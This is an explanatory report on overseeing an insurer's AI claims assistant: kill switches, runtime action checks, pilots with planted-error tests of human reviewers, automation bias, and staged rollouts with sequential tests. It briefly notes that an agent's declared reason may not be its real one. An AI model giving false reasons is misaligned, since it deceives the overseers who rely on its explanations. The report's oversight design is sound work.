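The insurer can copy much of this. It can set limits on the number and value of payments, make the assistant stop when it reaches them, and let only named people restart it. It can also record which version of the assistant produced each decision. The chief risk officer's team would be the independent monitor.

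A trading firm's alarms are harder for insurers and lenders to copy. The firm can compare its orders with market prices within seconds and see how much it has bought. An insurer gets no such signal when it wrongly denies a claim, and a lender can wait months for one. Suppose a lender makes 700 loans a month and a fault leads it to approve people who can't afford them. If defaults take nine months to become noticeable, it will have made 6,300 loans by then. It could watch for missed first payments or a change in the average income of approved borrowers, but these are only clues. Wrong refusals may not show up in its repayment records at all.

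Stopping can also do more harm in claims than in trading. A broker that cancels its unexecuted orders may lose money, but an insurer that halts its claims leaves people waiting with leaking roofs. Similarly, some members of the Artificial Intelligence Consortium worried that using a kill switch on a faulty system could also impede payments across the financial system. An insurer should therefore decide in advance which claims must continue during a halt, such as those for urgent repairs, and reserve handlers for them.

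The Bank of England is also looking at switches that would halt trading across a whole market, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading 'kill switches' to contain AI meltdowns*. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor, said that relying on a person to oversee every agent action was unlikely to be realistic, Seers reported. Her argument is convincing for trading, where an agent may act thousands of times a minute, but much weaker for 333 small claims a day.

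### Checking each action before it runs

A kill switch acts after something has begun to go wrong, but software can also check each action before it takes effect. In July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore, together with financial and technology companies, presented a framework for such checks called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR).

Under SAFR, an agent must declare what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence. Software confirms the agent's identity and checks the proposed action against the firm's rules. It then blocks the action, sends it to a person, allows it, or allows it but flags it for monitoring. It records every outcome in a log designed to reveal tampering, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026). The framework covers agents that approve credit or settle insurance claims, and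 firms can add it to existing agents through a gateway that intercepts their requests, Fintech News Singapore reported. SAFR is not regulatory guidance and doesn't set out what supervisors expect, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026).

A checkpoint like this could stop the assistant from paying £501, paying a claim twice or sending a denial that no handler has approved. The insurer could also return to human approval fairly easily, by changing one rule to send every action to a person. But the checkpoint can enforce only the rules it has, so if the assistant misreads an exclusion and a careless handler signs the denial, the action may satisfy every rule and still be wrong. The assistant's stated reason also gives limited protection, since it may not be the real one.

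### Drills, false alarms and reluctance

The insurer won't know whether the switch works until someone uses it. During shadow mode, staff can trigger a halt and time how long the assistant takes to stop. They can include some half-finished claims in the test and check whether any are lost or paid twice. Handlers should then take over the work for at least a day, because a drill that ends when the software stops doesn't test the fallback.

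RTS 6 requires trading firms to test their continuity arrangements every year, including how they would shut down an algorithm. They must also test their systems at twice the highest volumes of the previous six months, and periodically check that the right staff can reach each other out of hours. An insurer could similarly rehearse a halt by simulating a storm in which claims have doubled and the duty manager is at home. It should repeat the drill whenever it changes the payment system, since a switch that worked in March may not stop software installed in June. IMDA, Singapore's regulator for technology and media, also recommends regular audits of human oversight to check that it remains effective.

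Sensitive alarms catch faults sooner but also go off when nothing is wrong. The table compares two rules for returning the assistant to human approval, assuming handlers check 20 random decisions a day.

| Rule | False alarms if the error rate is 1% | Chance of catching a 10% error rate on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at two errors | One every 59 days | 61% |
| Stop at three errors | One every 1,000 days | 32% |

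A false alarm that sends one day's 333 claims back to handlers for full decisions takes up about 111 hours of their time, or £3,300 at £30 an hour. The stricter rule would cause about six false alarms a year, costing £20,000. But it would catch the 10% fault about a day and a half sooner on average, saving nearly £30,000 at the earlier estimate of £20,000 a day. The stricter rule is worth having if the insurer expects such a fault once a year, but probably not if it expects one every five years. This calculation doesn't account for the fact that staff may start to ignore an alarm that is usually wrong.

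Even after a genuine alarm, a manager may hesitate to stop the system, because an unnecessary halt causes a visible backlog and an awkward meeting, while the harm from waiting is harder to see. A manager who has publicly praised the assistant has another reason to wait for one more day of data.

An automatic stop reduces this problem because the manager then has to justify restarting the assistant. Nobody should be able to raise the threshold during an alarm. The insurer should also promise not to punish anyone for a reasonable stop that turns out to be unnecessary. The chief risk officer should review the alarms that staff ignored as well as those they acted on.

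### Putting right the harm already done

Stopping the assistant does not help customers who have already received wrong decisions. In the earlier example, where the denial rate rose from 10% to 12%, about 115 customers received wrong denials before the alarm. If one in 20 appeals, the insurer will hear from about six of them and will have to find the others itself.

The search should begin on the last date for which the insurer has good evidence that the assistant was working properly, which may be well before the alarm. Over those 17 days the insurer sent about 680 denials. At 15 minutes each, handlers could review them all in 170 hours. They should also check a random sample of payments, since the same fault may have made some too small.

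This is possible only if the insurer kept the claim file as the assistant saw it, along with the assistant's version, its decision and the reason it gave. SAFR's records have a similar purpose. According to Baker McKenzie, they are meant to support remediation when results differ from what the firm intended. The insurer should start keeping such records before launch, because it may be unable to reconstruct them later.

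The review will also need some of the same staff as the fallback. If a fault has run for a month and the insurer has to review all 10,000 decisions, the work will take 2,500 hours, or about 18 full-time handlers for a month, on top of the 24 deciding new claims. The insurer should review urgent cases first, such as a denied claim for a leak that may still be damaging a home.

The insurer then needs to write to the affected customers and pay them without waiting for a complaint. Paying the original claim may not cover the full loss. A customer who was wrongly refused £400 for a boiler repair might have borrowed the money at high interest or spent a week in a hotel, and the insurer should ask about such costs. Recovering £30 from each customer who was slightly overpaid could cost more than it brings in and would penalise people for the insurer's mistake.

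A lender has a harder task. It can invite wrongly refused applicants to apply again, but a family may already have lost the house it wanted to buy. If the lender approved loans that people couldn't afford, it may need to reduce the interest or write off part of the debt. Cancelling the loans would not help borrowers who have already spent the money.

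## Running a pilot with human review

A pilot is a limited trial in which a system's outputs affect real customers or staff. The insurer's assistant is not ready for one without human review. In shadow mode it got an estimated 1.8% of claims wrong, above the 1% limit the insurer had set for decisions nobody would review. But handlers working alone got 4.4% wrong, so the head of claims proposes combining the two. On the chief risk officer's advice, the board records the failed test and approves a three-month pilot in which a handler signs every decision. The 1% limit now applies to errors the handler misses.

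The pilot therefore has to measure both how well the assistant decides and how well people check its decisions. According to Lewis Silkin, most of the agents in the British survey of autumn 2026 depended on the same kind of human check.

### Which claims and which customers

The insurer caps the pilot at 2,000 claims a month. If the assistant is wrong about 2% of the time and the handlers catch none of its errors, 40 wrong decisions a month will get through, costing about £24,000. Software picks the claims at random from every type the assistant may handle, before anyone has read them.

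Leaving out customers who could struggle, such as people who are ill or who don't write English easily, would protect them during the three-month pilot. But the insurer would learn nothing about how the assistant treats them, and would probably include them after launch anyway. The Paypers reported that the FCA counts excluding vulnerable consumers by default as poor practice. The FCA's examples of good practice include a firm whose chatbot used a live list of warning signs to flag people who might need a human adviser. The insurer could do the same and send flagged claims to its most experienced handlers.

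Customers should also know that an AI system is involved. The National Law Review reports that, in the FCA's view, firms using AI responsibly explain how they use it and what its limits are. One firm that used AI to reword its replies to complaints first tested the new wording on a sample of consumers, who found it clearer. The insurer can test its denial letters the same way before the pilot starts.

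Some customers will ask for a person to decide their claim without the assistant. The insurer should agree, but still count those claims in the group the software first assigned them to. If people with complicated claims tend to opt out and the insurer drops those claims from the results, the assistant will seem more accurate only because the hard claims are missing.

### A group that keeps the old process

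Another 2,000 randomly chosen claims a month go to handlers who decide them without the assistant. Without this comparison group, the insurer would have to compare the pilot with an earlier period, when the weather and the backlog were different. A pilot that starts in April will look like an improvement on a January with many burst-pipe claims, even if the assistant has no effect.

If the same handlers work on both groups, a habit of signing quickly may spread to the claims they decide alone. Separate teams avoid this, but differences between the handlers will then account for part of any difference between the groups. The insurer assigns 12 handlers to each team by lot. Over three months, each handler in the assisted team signs about 500 pilot decisions. Even if the results for each handler's claims are only slightly alike, with a correlation of 0.01, the variance is about six times what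 it would be for independent claims (1 + 499 × 0.01). The 6,000 assisted claims then give only about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. An insurer with four handlers would do better to have each of them work some weeks with the assistant and some without it, in random order.

Graders from outside both teams then re-decide a random sample of 1,000 claims from each group, without knowing which group each claim came from. If the old process is wrong 4.4% of the time and the assisted one about 1%, they will find around 44 errors in one group and 10 in the other, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

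Showing that the assisted process meets the 1% limit is much harder. If its true error rate is 0.8%, the graders would have to review about 6,700 decisions for even a 50% chance of showing, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%. That is more decisions than the pilot will produce, and reviewing them would take nearly 1,700 hours. The insurer would probably gain more by spending that time improving the assistant or the checking.

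### How long it runs and what ends it early

In the first week of a pilot, handlers will read the drafts closely because they know the project team is watching. Their habits take longer to form, which is one reason to run the pilot for three months. If customers have eight weeks to appeal, the insurer should keep counting appeals for eight weeks after the last decision. The pilot also needs a fixed end date, because without one it may become a launch that nobody approved.

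The chief risk officer writes down what would end the pilot early. Either one severe error that reaches a customer or clearly more wrong denials than in the comparison group is enough. If that happens, handlers take back the assistant's claims using the procedure they rehearsed in shadow mode. A good first month does not justify finishing early, because the results may be luck and the handlers have not yet had time to get bored.

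### How easy claims and keen staff flatter the result

Suppose 70% of the insurer's claims are simple and have complete paperwork, and the assistant gets 0.5% of them wrong. The other 30% are messy, and it gets 5.5% of those wrong, so its overall error rate is 2%. Suppose also that five handlers volunteer for the pilot and catch 80% of the assistant's errors, while the other 19 would catch 40%. All 24 would catch about 48%. The table shows what each kind of pilot would lead the insurer to expect when the assistant takes on all 10,000 claims a month.

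| Pilot | Assistant's error rate | Share of errors caught | Escaped errors expected a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple claims, volunteers | 0.5% | 80% | 10 |
| Simple claims, all handlers | 0.5% | 48% | 26 |
| All claims, volunteers | 2% | 80% | 40 |
| All claims, all handlers | 2% | 48% | 103 |

A head of claims who started the pilot with simple claims and volunteer handlers could truthfully report a rate equivalent to ten escaped errors a month. After launch, 103 errors would escape each month, even though neither the assistant nor any handler had got worse.

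Starting with simple claims can still be sensible because it limits the harm, but the result isn't good evidence about messy claims. Volunteers may not be better checkers, since someone excited about the assistant may trust it more than a sceptic would. The insurer can't know which way the bias runs, so it is safer to choose the checkers by lot. A pilot team may also have a light caseload and an engineer from the supplier nearby, while twenty-four handlers dealing with a storm will have neither.

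### Why people stop checking

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. A handler may act on a wrong recommendation, such as by signing a denial based on a misread exclusion. Or the handler may miss a problem, such as a receipt dated after the customer reported the loss, because the assistant didn't mention it.

Hsu and colleagues cite a long line of research, including Bainbridge's analysis of people who supervise machines, experiments on complacency and bias, and studies of drivers who must take back control of a partly automated car. They read it as showing that people who monitor a competent system become worse at stepping in when it fails. They grow slow and disengaged and approve by reflex, whereas a system that failed often would give them a reason to keep looking.

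The insurer can test its own staff for automation bias. A low catch rate isn't enough to show it, because some errors are hard for anyone to spot. So the insurer gives each of 200 old claims with known answers to two handlers. One sees only the file, while the other also sees a wrong draft from the assistant. Suppose the handlers without a draft get 170 claims right (85%) and those with a wrong draft get 120 right (60%). The effect of the draft is the difference of 25 percentage points, give or take about 8. Of the second group's 80 errors, about 30 would have happened anyway, and the draft caused the other 50.

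If handlers do better before they see a draft, the insurer could have them record their own decision first on every denial. That would use up much of the time the assistant saves on those claims, but only a tenth of claims end in denial, so it would take less time overall than doing the same for every payment.

### When success weakens the checks

Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, argue that an AI system's success erodes human review. People may check its advice at first, but they come to accept it after seeing it give good advice many times. The system earns this trust on simple, safe and repetitive tasks, and managers then give it harder ones. If it performs as well as people at a much lower cost, senior management will welcome the change. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore doubt that anyone can keep AI in a strictly advisory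 role for long, and they expect it to become the decision-maker in effect, whether or not anyone intended it.

This could happen at the insurer without anyone being lazy. A handler who signs 167 pilot decisions a month will encounter three or four errors if the assistant is wrong 2% of the time, but only one every three months if a better version is wrong 0.2% of the time. Reading every file closely for three months to find one mistake is dull, and most days it seems to achieve nothing.

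Less checking does less harm when the system makes fewer mistakes, so some loss of vigilance is reasonable, but it can cancel the improvement. Suppose an update halves the assistant's error rate from 2% to 1%, and the handlers relax and catch 20% of errors instead of 60%. The share of decisions that are wrong and reach customers stays at 0.8%, and the handlers are less able to notice if a later update makes the assistant worse.

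Danielsson and Uthemann present no experiment to support their argument, and their main concern is financial regulators and the stability of the whole system. They give examples of technology that people first doubted and then trusted, such as computers that land aeroplanes, but the trust in those cases may well be deserved. Their argument is stronger where a system moves from work it has proved it can do to work it hasn't, as when handlers who have learned to trust the assistant on cracked phones start signing its decisions on leaks. They also treat the drift as close to inevitable, which seems too pessimistic for a firm that measures its reviewers, though a firm that doesn't will probably not see it happening.

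### Robo-signing

A required signature can become a formality even without AI. In many US states, a lender must go to court to repossess a home, and it supports its case with an affidavit, a sworn statement by someone who knows the loan's records. In 2010 it emerged that employees of large mortgage companies had been signing these affidavits in bulk without reading the files or knowing whether the statements were true, a practice that became known as robo-signing.

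Every file had a signature, so a count of affidavits signed by a human would have shown perfect compliance. But the courts were relying on a check that had not taken place. A careful employee might also have signed the affidavits for the many borrowers who were behind on their payments, but the check was meant to catch the files where the records were wrong. The patients suing Cigna allege something similar about doctors who signed off denials in batches.

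Robo-signing differs from automation bias because the signers never read the files and so could not have been persuaded by them. Workload is the usual cause. Someone who must sign 400 documents in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, and training in careful reading won't help.

The insurer could make the same mistake in its budget. Suppose the business case for the assistant allows a handler two minutes to approve a draft. At 10,000 claims a month, that is 333 hours of work, or fewer than three full-time handlers. If reading the claim form, the policy and the photographs really takes eight minutes, the insurer needs between nine and ten. If it budgets for only three, they won't have time to read all the documents, and the review will be nominal from the start.

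### Measuring the reviewers

The number of approvals doesn't measure how well people check what they approve. Hsu and colleagues mention that agents at the Singaporean bank DBS draft corporate credit assessments for about 1,500 employees, and that the payments company Stripe accepts more than 1,300 agent-written code changes a week after human review, but these figures don't show how many mistakes the reviewers find. Hsu and colleagues suggest looking at how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit or reject a draft, and how many deliberately planted errors they catch.

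The spread of approval times is more useful than the average. An average of four minutes could mean that handlers spend about four minutes on every draft, or that they approve half in ten seconds and spend nearly eight minutes on the rest. Some fast approvals are reasonable, since a valid claim for a cracked phone may need only a glance at the photograph and receipt, but approving a drafted denial in ten seconds is much more worrying.

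The share of drafts that handlers reject or correct means little until the insurer compares it with the assistant's error rate. If the assistant is wrong 2% of the time and handlers change the decision in only 0.3% of claims, they are missing at least 85% of the errors. If they change 5%, they must be changing many correct decisions. The insurer should leave cosmetic edits out of this count, because a handler who rewrites every greeting would otherwise appear highly engaged.

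Planting errors is the most direct way to measure whether handlers catch them. Staff copy closed claims, change the names, attach a draft with a known mistake to each, and add them unmarked to the handlers' queue. If a handler signs one, software stops the letter and payment from going out. Staff have to test that software first, because if it failed, the insurer could send a real person a denial it knew was wrong.

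Over the pilot, the insurer plants 200 errors and the handlers catch 120, a catch rate of 60%. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 200), or about 7 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 53% and 67%. If the assistant is wrong 2% of the time and the handlers miss 40% of its errors, 0.8% of all decisions are uncaught errors. That is within the 1% limit, but it is an estimate that depends on both the catch rate and the 2% error rate, and the shadow test did not rule out an error rate above 3%.

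The overall catch rate can overstate how many real errors handlers will catch if the planted errors are a different mix. Suppose handlers caught 90 of 100 planted errors that were wrong amounts, but only 30 of 100 that were misread exclusions. If 80% of the assistant's real errors are misread exclusions, handlers will catch only 42% of real errors (0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 30%), and about 1.2% of decisions will be wrong when they reach customers. The insurer should therefore model the planted errors on the mistakes it found in shadow mode.

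The catch rate may also be falling. The same 120 could be 50 out of 67 in the first month, 40 out of 67 in the second and 30 out of 66 in the third. The average is still 60%, but the latest rate is 45%, which would leave 1.1% of decisions wrong. The 45% is the better figure for planning the fourth month.

Handlers can also introduce errors by changing correct drafts. If they spoil 0.5% of the correct drafts, the error rate in finished decisions rises from 0.8% to about 1.3%. Planted errors can't reveal this, so the graders who review finished decisions have to look for it. An insurer that disciplines handlers for every planted error they miss will probably make the problem worse, because rejecting drafts becomes the safe choice.

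Individual scores are too imprecise to justify discipline. If 200 planted errors are split among 12 handlers, each handler sees about 17, and a score of 60% on 17 errors could easily be off by 23 percentage points. It is fairer to tell everyone that the queue contains planted errors, without saying which they are, and to use the results to change the process. Planting errors also makes mistakes more common than usual, which may keep handlers more alert. The catch rate may therefore drop if the insurer stops planting them when the pilot ends.

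Real errors that handlers catch are worth recording too. A handler who stops the assistant from denying an urgent repair has prevented harm, but the assistant's draft still shows what it would have done alone. The FCA has confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses, according to The Legal 500.

### Classing a pilot by what really happens

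The board approved the pilot at tier T2, but under the scheme Hsu and colleagues propose, it would be at T3 if the handlers approved the AI's outputs without considering them.

The insurer's board requires a handler to approve every denial, so an assistant whose denials go through unread has more authority than the board allowed. The insurer would have to judge it by the error limit for a system with no human check. At a 2% error rate, it would exceed that limit, and the chief risk officer would have to end the pilot or fix the review process.

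Hsu and colleagues don't say how poor the checking must be before it counts as reflexive, so the insurer must set its own threshold. At a 2% error rate, handlers must catch at least half of the errors to keep uncaught errors to 1% or less. The insurer could require the whole margin of error around their catch rate to lie above 50%. A score of 120 out of 200 would pass because its range starts at about 53%, but 110 would fail because its range starts at about 48%.

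Approval logs alone could be misleading, because if the assistant were nearly perfect, careful handlers would approve almost everything and their logs might look much like those of careless ones. The only way to tell the two apart is to plant errors and see whether the handlers catch them. The tiers also draw a sharp line where human control is a matter of degree, since handlers who catch 60% of errors are neither rubber-stamping nor fully in control.

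Hsu and colleagues suggest keeping people engaged by requiring them to take part when a specific hazard or regulatory duty arises. For example, a handler might have to select the policy clause that excludes a claim before the denial button works. At T2, the reviewer should also see exactly what an approval will affect, so the screen could read "refuse £400 for boiler repair" instead of "approve draft".

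Some firms at the Bank of England's roundtables said that the rise of agentic AI challenged the idea of a "human-in-the-loop", and several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. Their doubt, like Sarah Breeden's, matters less at the pace at which small claims are handled.

### The FCA's live tests

Banks and insurers in Britain have been running pilots with help from their regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Before starting its AI Live Testing programme, the FCA asked for views and received 67 responses, only 15 of them from firms it regulates. According to the FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025), many firms reported "proof of concept paralysis", in which a trial shows that the technology has merit but the firm never puts it into use. Respondents also said that a model can behave very differently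 than it did in earlier tests.

Respondents asked whether 90% accuracy would be sufficient or whether it should be 95%, and whether a system must match people or be significantly better. At the insurer, 90% would mean 1,000 wrong decisions a month and 95% would mean 500, so neither would be acceptable without a very good check. One firm, however, complained that people expect an AI system to be almost perfect even when it would do better than a human. The document reports these views but does not resolve them.

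The first cohort had seven members, including NatWest, Monzo, Santander and Scottish Widows, the pensions arm of Lloyds. Their uses included debt resolution, financial advice and customer engagement, according to Digital Watch's *FCA launches AI Live Testing for UK financial firms*. The tests lasted about six months and involved real customers in a controlled setting, according to Bloomberg's *Barclays, Lloyds, UBS Among Banks Picked by UK FCA for AI Tests* (2026).

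The FCA (2026) then chose eight more participants, including Barclays, Experian, UBS and, for a second time, Scottish Widows. They began testing in April 2026 and were due to finish by the end of the year. Their projects include support for investment decisions, explanations of credit scores, payments made by agents, and checks for money laundering. Advai, a London company, handles the technical side of the testing.

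The FCA plans to publish its evaluation in the first quarter of 2027. Its October 2026 examples of good and poor practice already draw partly on Live Testing, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, but such examples can't replace error rates. Even the evaluation may be of limited use for judging how AI performs at an ordinary firm, because the participants applied to take part, the FCA selected them, and they had expert help. In this they are rather like the insurer's five volunteers. Their projects are also too varied for a single average to mean much.

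### Lloyds' trial on its own staff

In November 2025 Lloyds was testing an AI assistant on its employees before offering it to customers. The assistant helps people manage spending, savings and investments. A user can discuss a payment with it, and it will plan and carry out the transaction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lloyds Tasks 7,000 Staffers With Testing Out AI Assistant* (2025). About 7,000 employees had run 12,000 trials, Retail Banker International reported.

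These numbers measure how much staff used the assistant, not how often it was right. If staff had checked all 12,000 answers and found them correct, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 0.025% (3 ÷ 12,000), an excellent result for questions like theirs. But staff averaged fewer than two trials each, too few to form a habit of trusting the assistant. Bank employees also know what an ISA is and can recognise a strange answer about one, which many customers can't. Some customers also have debts or other difficulties that an employee trying out a new tool is unlikely to mention.

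Starting with staff was still a cautious choice, because they were more likely than customers to notice and report a wrong answer. By 2026, 500,000 customers of Bank of Scotland, which Lloyds owns, were using the assistant, according to Computer Weekly's *Lloyds Bank staff have taken 400,000 AI courses since January* (2026). If each asked one question and the error rate were 0.025%, about 125 would get a wrong answer.

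Lloyds has also piloted a separate investment tool with a small group of Scottish Widows customers. It offers "guidance", which is more general than regulated advice. Reuters' *Lloyds pilots AI investment guidance tool as UK regulator studies impact* reported that the bank expected to widen the tool's use later in 2026. Lloyds also planned to expand its main assistant from the initial pilot to its full range of products, from mortgages to protection, according to Financial Reporter's *Lloyds Banking Group launches AI-powered financial assistant*. Good answers about spending would be weak evidence that the assistant is reliable on mortgages, where a customer may live with a mistake for years.

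## Widening use in steps

Suppose handlers catch most of the planted errors in the pilot, the supplier corrects how the assistant reads exclusions, and the new version makes four errors in a fresh test of 1,049 claims. The assistant now meets the 1% limit for decisions that nobody reviews. The head of claims wants to let it pay any claim of up to £500 without approval, the most the board allows. A staged rollout would get there by increasing the number of cases or the assistant's autonomy in steps, each conditional on the results of the last.

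### Four things that can grow

The assistant's work can grow in four ways: more cases, more money per case, more types of customer and more autonomy. More cases need more backup staff, and larger payments make fraud more profitable. A new type of customer may bring claims that the assistant handles badly, and more autonomy removes a check on its decisions.

In the loss formula, these changes multiply. Suppose the assistant handles four times as many claims, each error costs five times as much, and the insurer removes handlers who were catching 60% of errors. The monthly loss rises fiftyfold (4 × 5 × 2.5), even if the assistant's own error rate stays the same.

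Making several changes at once also makes a failure hard to trace. Suppose that in one month the insurer goes from 500 unapproved payments to 2,000, raises the limit from £100 to £500 and adds customers who sublet their flats. Wrong payments rise from 5 to 60. At the old error rate, 2,000 payments would produce about 20 wrong ones, but the other 40 could come from the larger claims, the new customers or both. The insurer would have to guess which change to undo, or undo all of them.

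*Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes a method used at Uber that gives each new software feature its own rollout for this reason. Several features can still be released at once, because each goes to its own randomly chosen group of users. An insurer with 500 claims in a step would struggle to do this, because each combination of changes would apply to too few claims to draw conclusions from.

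### What a small step saves and what it costs

If the assistant decided 5% of the insurer's claims for a month (500 claims) and its true error rate turned out to be 5%, it would make 25 wrong decisions, compared with 500 in a full launch. At £600 for each escaped error, the loss would be £15,000 instead of £300,000. Starting small only postpones the larger loss unless someone finds the errors before the next step.

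An even smaller step gives more protection but less information. At 1% of cases, the same error rate would harm only five customers a month, but the insurer would collect just 100 results a month. It would need three months to gather the 299 error-free results that show an error rate below 1%, compared with less than three weeks at 5% of cases.

A loss budget can help the insurer choose the size of a step. Suppose the board will risk £3,000 in the first month of payments made without prior approval, and wants no more than a 5% chance of losing more. If each wrong payment loses £200, the budget covers 15 errors. The assistant passed its test with a 1% error rate, but live work may be harder, so the chief risk officer plans for 2%.

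At a 2% error rate, the insurer would expect ten errors in 500 payments and have just under a 5% chance of more than 15. Dividing 15 by 2% gives 750 payments, which is too many because bad luck alone would push the number of errors above 15 more than 40% of the time.

### Published methods for sizing steps

Software companies have automated this kind of calculation. Zhao and colleagues recalculate the next step from the results so far, choosing the largest number of users that satisfies:

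P(N × δ ≤ −C | data) ≤ R

N is the total number of users who would have the new feature, δ is its estimated effect on each user, C is the loss the company will tolerate, and R is the acceptable chance of exceeding that loss. If early results are poor or uncertain, the permitted step shrinks, possibly to zero.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on data from a real rollout, adding an artificial fault that changed a key measure by about 5%. With R set at 10%, the method exceeded the loss limit in 12% of trials. A fixed ladder of 1%, 5%, 20% and 50% of users stayed within the limit equally often, but took 58 hours on average to detect the fault instead of 44. A faster fixed ladder, which went from 1% straight to 10%, exceeded the limit in 22% of trials. They nevertheless recommend starting with a fixed ladder, which is easier to build and understand, and that seems right for an insurer too.

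In *Balancing Risk and Reward* (2023), Li, Mao and Bojinov spread one budget over a whole release. If a company accepts a 5% chance of exceeding the budget across ten stages, it can allow each stage a chance of about 0.5% (1 − 0.95^(1/10)). The researchers simulated several kinds of release 5,000 times each. For most kinds, about 1.2% of releases exceeded the budget, well within the 5% allowed.

The method used the results of earlier stages to set the size of each new one, so it failed when the new version's effect kept getting worse. The insurer could face the same problem if fraudsters gradually learned which photographs the assistant accepts.

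Both methods also depend on learning the results quickly. Uber can see within hours whether people are still booking trips, but a lender may wait months for defaults to show. A lender should therefore cap the total number of system-approved loans whose outcomes are still unknown, as well as the number it makes each month.

### Why stopping at the first good result misleads

Each check of the results gives a poor assistant another chance to pass by luck. This makes it risky to check every few days and widen the assistant's use as soon as the results look good, as the head of claims will naturally want to do.

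The insurer chose its 1,049-claim test from four options, the smallest of which allowed no errors in 299 claims. An assistant with a true error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing any one of these tests. If the team checks the results at each of the four sample sizes and stops at the first pass, that chance rises to about 12%.

Online companies have had this problem for years with A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on randomly chosen users. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) warns that repeated testing can produce false positives far more often than the stated rate. *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016) notes that if a company checks an ordinary test indefinitely, the chance of a false positive approaches 100%.

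One solution is to plan a few looks and require stronger evidence at each. The simplest version divides the 5% equally among four looks, so the first would require 437 clean claims instead of 299. Perini, Garrard and colleagues (2026) develop a more efficient version in *Let Them Peek* for companies that run many product tests. They point out that standard methods assume each batch of results is independent of the last, but results on online platforms are strongly correlated from day to day. The insurer's results can be similarly correlated after a storm.

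The insurer's staff should still read every error as it comes in and stop the assistant if something is seriously wrong. The stricter rules are for deciding to give the assistant more authority.

### A test for checking after every claim

The statistician Abraham Wald developed a sequential test that allows a check after every case. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains that the test compares two possible error rates and uses a stopping rule, chosen in advance, to limit the chance of wrongly choosing either one. The insurer compares an error rate of 1%, which it could accept, with one of 3%, which it could not, and allows a 5% chance of choosing wrongly in either case.

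The score starts at zero and changes with each graded claim:

- An error adds 1.10, which is ln(0.03 ÷ 0.01), because errors are three times as likely at 3% as at 1%.
- A correct decision subtracts 0.0204, because ln(0.97 ÷ 0.99) = −0.0204.
- The test ends in favour of 3% at +2.94 and in favour of 1% at −2.94. These limits are plus and minus ln(0.95 ÷ 0.05).

If there are no errors, the score reaches the lower limit after 145 claims (2.94 ÷ 0.0204). Each error adds about 55 claims to that total.

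| Errors so far | Claims needed to favour 1% | The test favours 3% if these errors come within |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 145 | Not possible |
| 1 | 200 | Not possible |
| 2 | 254 | Not possible |
| 3 | 309 | The first 20 claims |
| 4 | 364 | The first 75 claims |

The test takes roughly 300 claims on average if the true error rate is 1%, and about 100 if it is 5%. At 500 claims a month, with each graded promptly, the insurer would usually stop an assistant with a 5% error rate within about a week, after five or six errors instead of 25.

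The test is quick because it determines only which of two error rates fits the results better, which is weaker than proving that the rate is below 1%. After 145 clean claims, the upper confidence bound on the error rate is still about 2%. An assistant with a true error rate of 1.8%, the estimate from shadow mode, would be well over the limit but have roughly an even chance of passing. The insurer can reasonably use this test to move between small steps, but it needs the 1,049-claim test before it exposes many more customers.

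Unlike Wald's test, anytime-valid methods let a firm stop testing at an unplanned time. They suit a company whose managers will look at the results regardless of the plan, but an insurer that can keep to its stopping rule needs them less.

### The insurer's ladder

The insurer now writes out every step before starting the first. In that plan, it sets a promotion criterion, the result the assistant must reach before it moves up, and a demotion rule for what will send it back.

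| Step | What grows | Exposure cap per month | Promotion criterion | Demotion rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cases: the assistant drafts more decisions, and handlers sign them all | 5,000 drafts | Handlers' catch rate on 200 planted errors is clearly above 50% | A catch rate below 50% returns it to the pilot's 2,000 drafts |
| 2 | Autonomy: it pays claims of up to £100 that have a matching receipt | 500 unapproved payments, £50,000 in total | The sequential test favours 1% | If the test favours 3%, handlers approve every payment again |
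| 3 | Cases: more of the same payments | 2,000 payments, £200,000 | At most five errors in 1,049 graded payments | Two errors in a day's sample of 20 return it to human approval |
| 4 | Value: payments of up to £500 | 2,000 payments, £600,000 | At most five errors in 1,049 graded payments above £100 | Two errors in a day's sample return the limit to £100 |
| 5 | Customers: people who sublet their flats | 100 payments to them, within the 2,000 | No errors in 299 of these payments | Two errors in a month return these claims to handlers |
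| 6 | Cases: all eligible claims | 6,000 payments, £1.8 million | None, because this is the board's ceiling | Two errors in a day's sample return it to human approval |

Handlers sign every denial at all six steps. A severe error that reaches a customer returns every payment to human approval, whatever the step.

Software enforces the caps and sends any further claims to handlers. It chooses the eligible claims at random throughout the month, because the first 500 might otherwise all come from the first few days. The final cap of 6,000 matches the insurer's backup capacity and falls if that capacity falls.

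The caution in step 5 has drawbacks when a group is small. Customers who sublet make about 200 claims a month. If half of those end in a small payment, the insurer will need three months to reach 299 payments. Even an assistant with a true error rate of 0.2% would have a 45% chance of making at least one error in those 299.

Failing a promotion test shouldn't automatically mean demotion. An assistant that is wrong 0.5% of the time has a 57% chance of passing each 1,049-claim test, so it has about a one-in-three chance of passing the tests for both steps 3 and 4 on the first attempt. If it fails, it stays at its current step until the insurer has investigated the errors and tested it on new claims. The chief risk officer should see the failed result alongside the later one, because repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely.

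Other proposed ladders also make demotion easier than promotion. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that include AI systems, recommends waiting at least three, five and eight work cycles before successive promotions. A critical error leads to immediate demotion, and any team member can trigger a demotion without formal approval. A firm with few cases may learn very little in three cycles, so counting graded decisions, as the insurer does, is safer.

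*The Digital Apprentice* (2026) bases promotion on how often people correct an AI agent's work, but warns that a low correction rate may mean the reviewers have stopped checking carefully. The insurer avoids this problem at step 1 with planted errors. From step 2, its graders re-decide the claims without seeing the assistant's answers.

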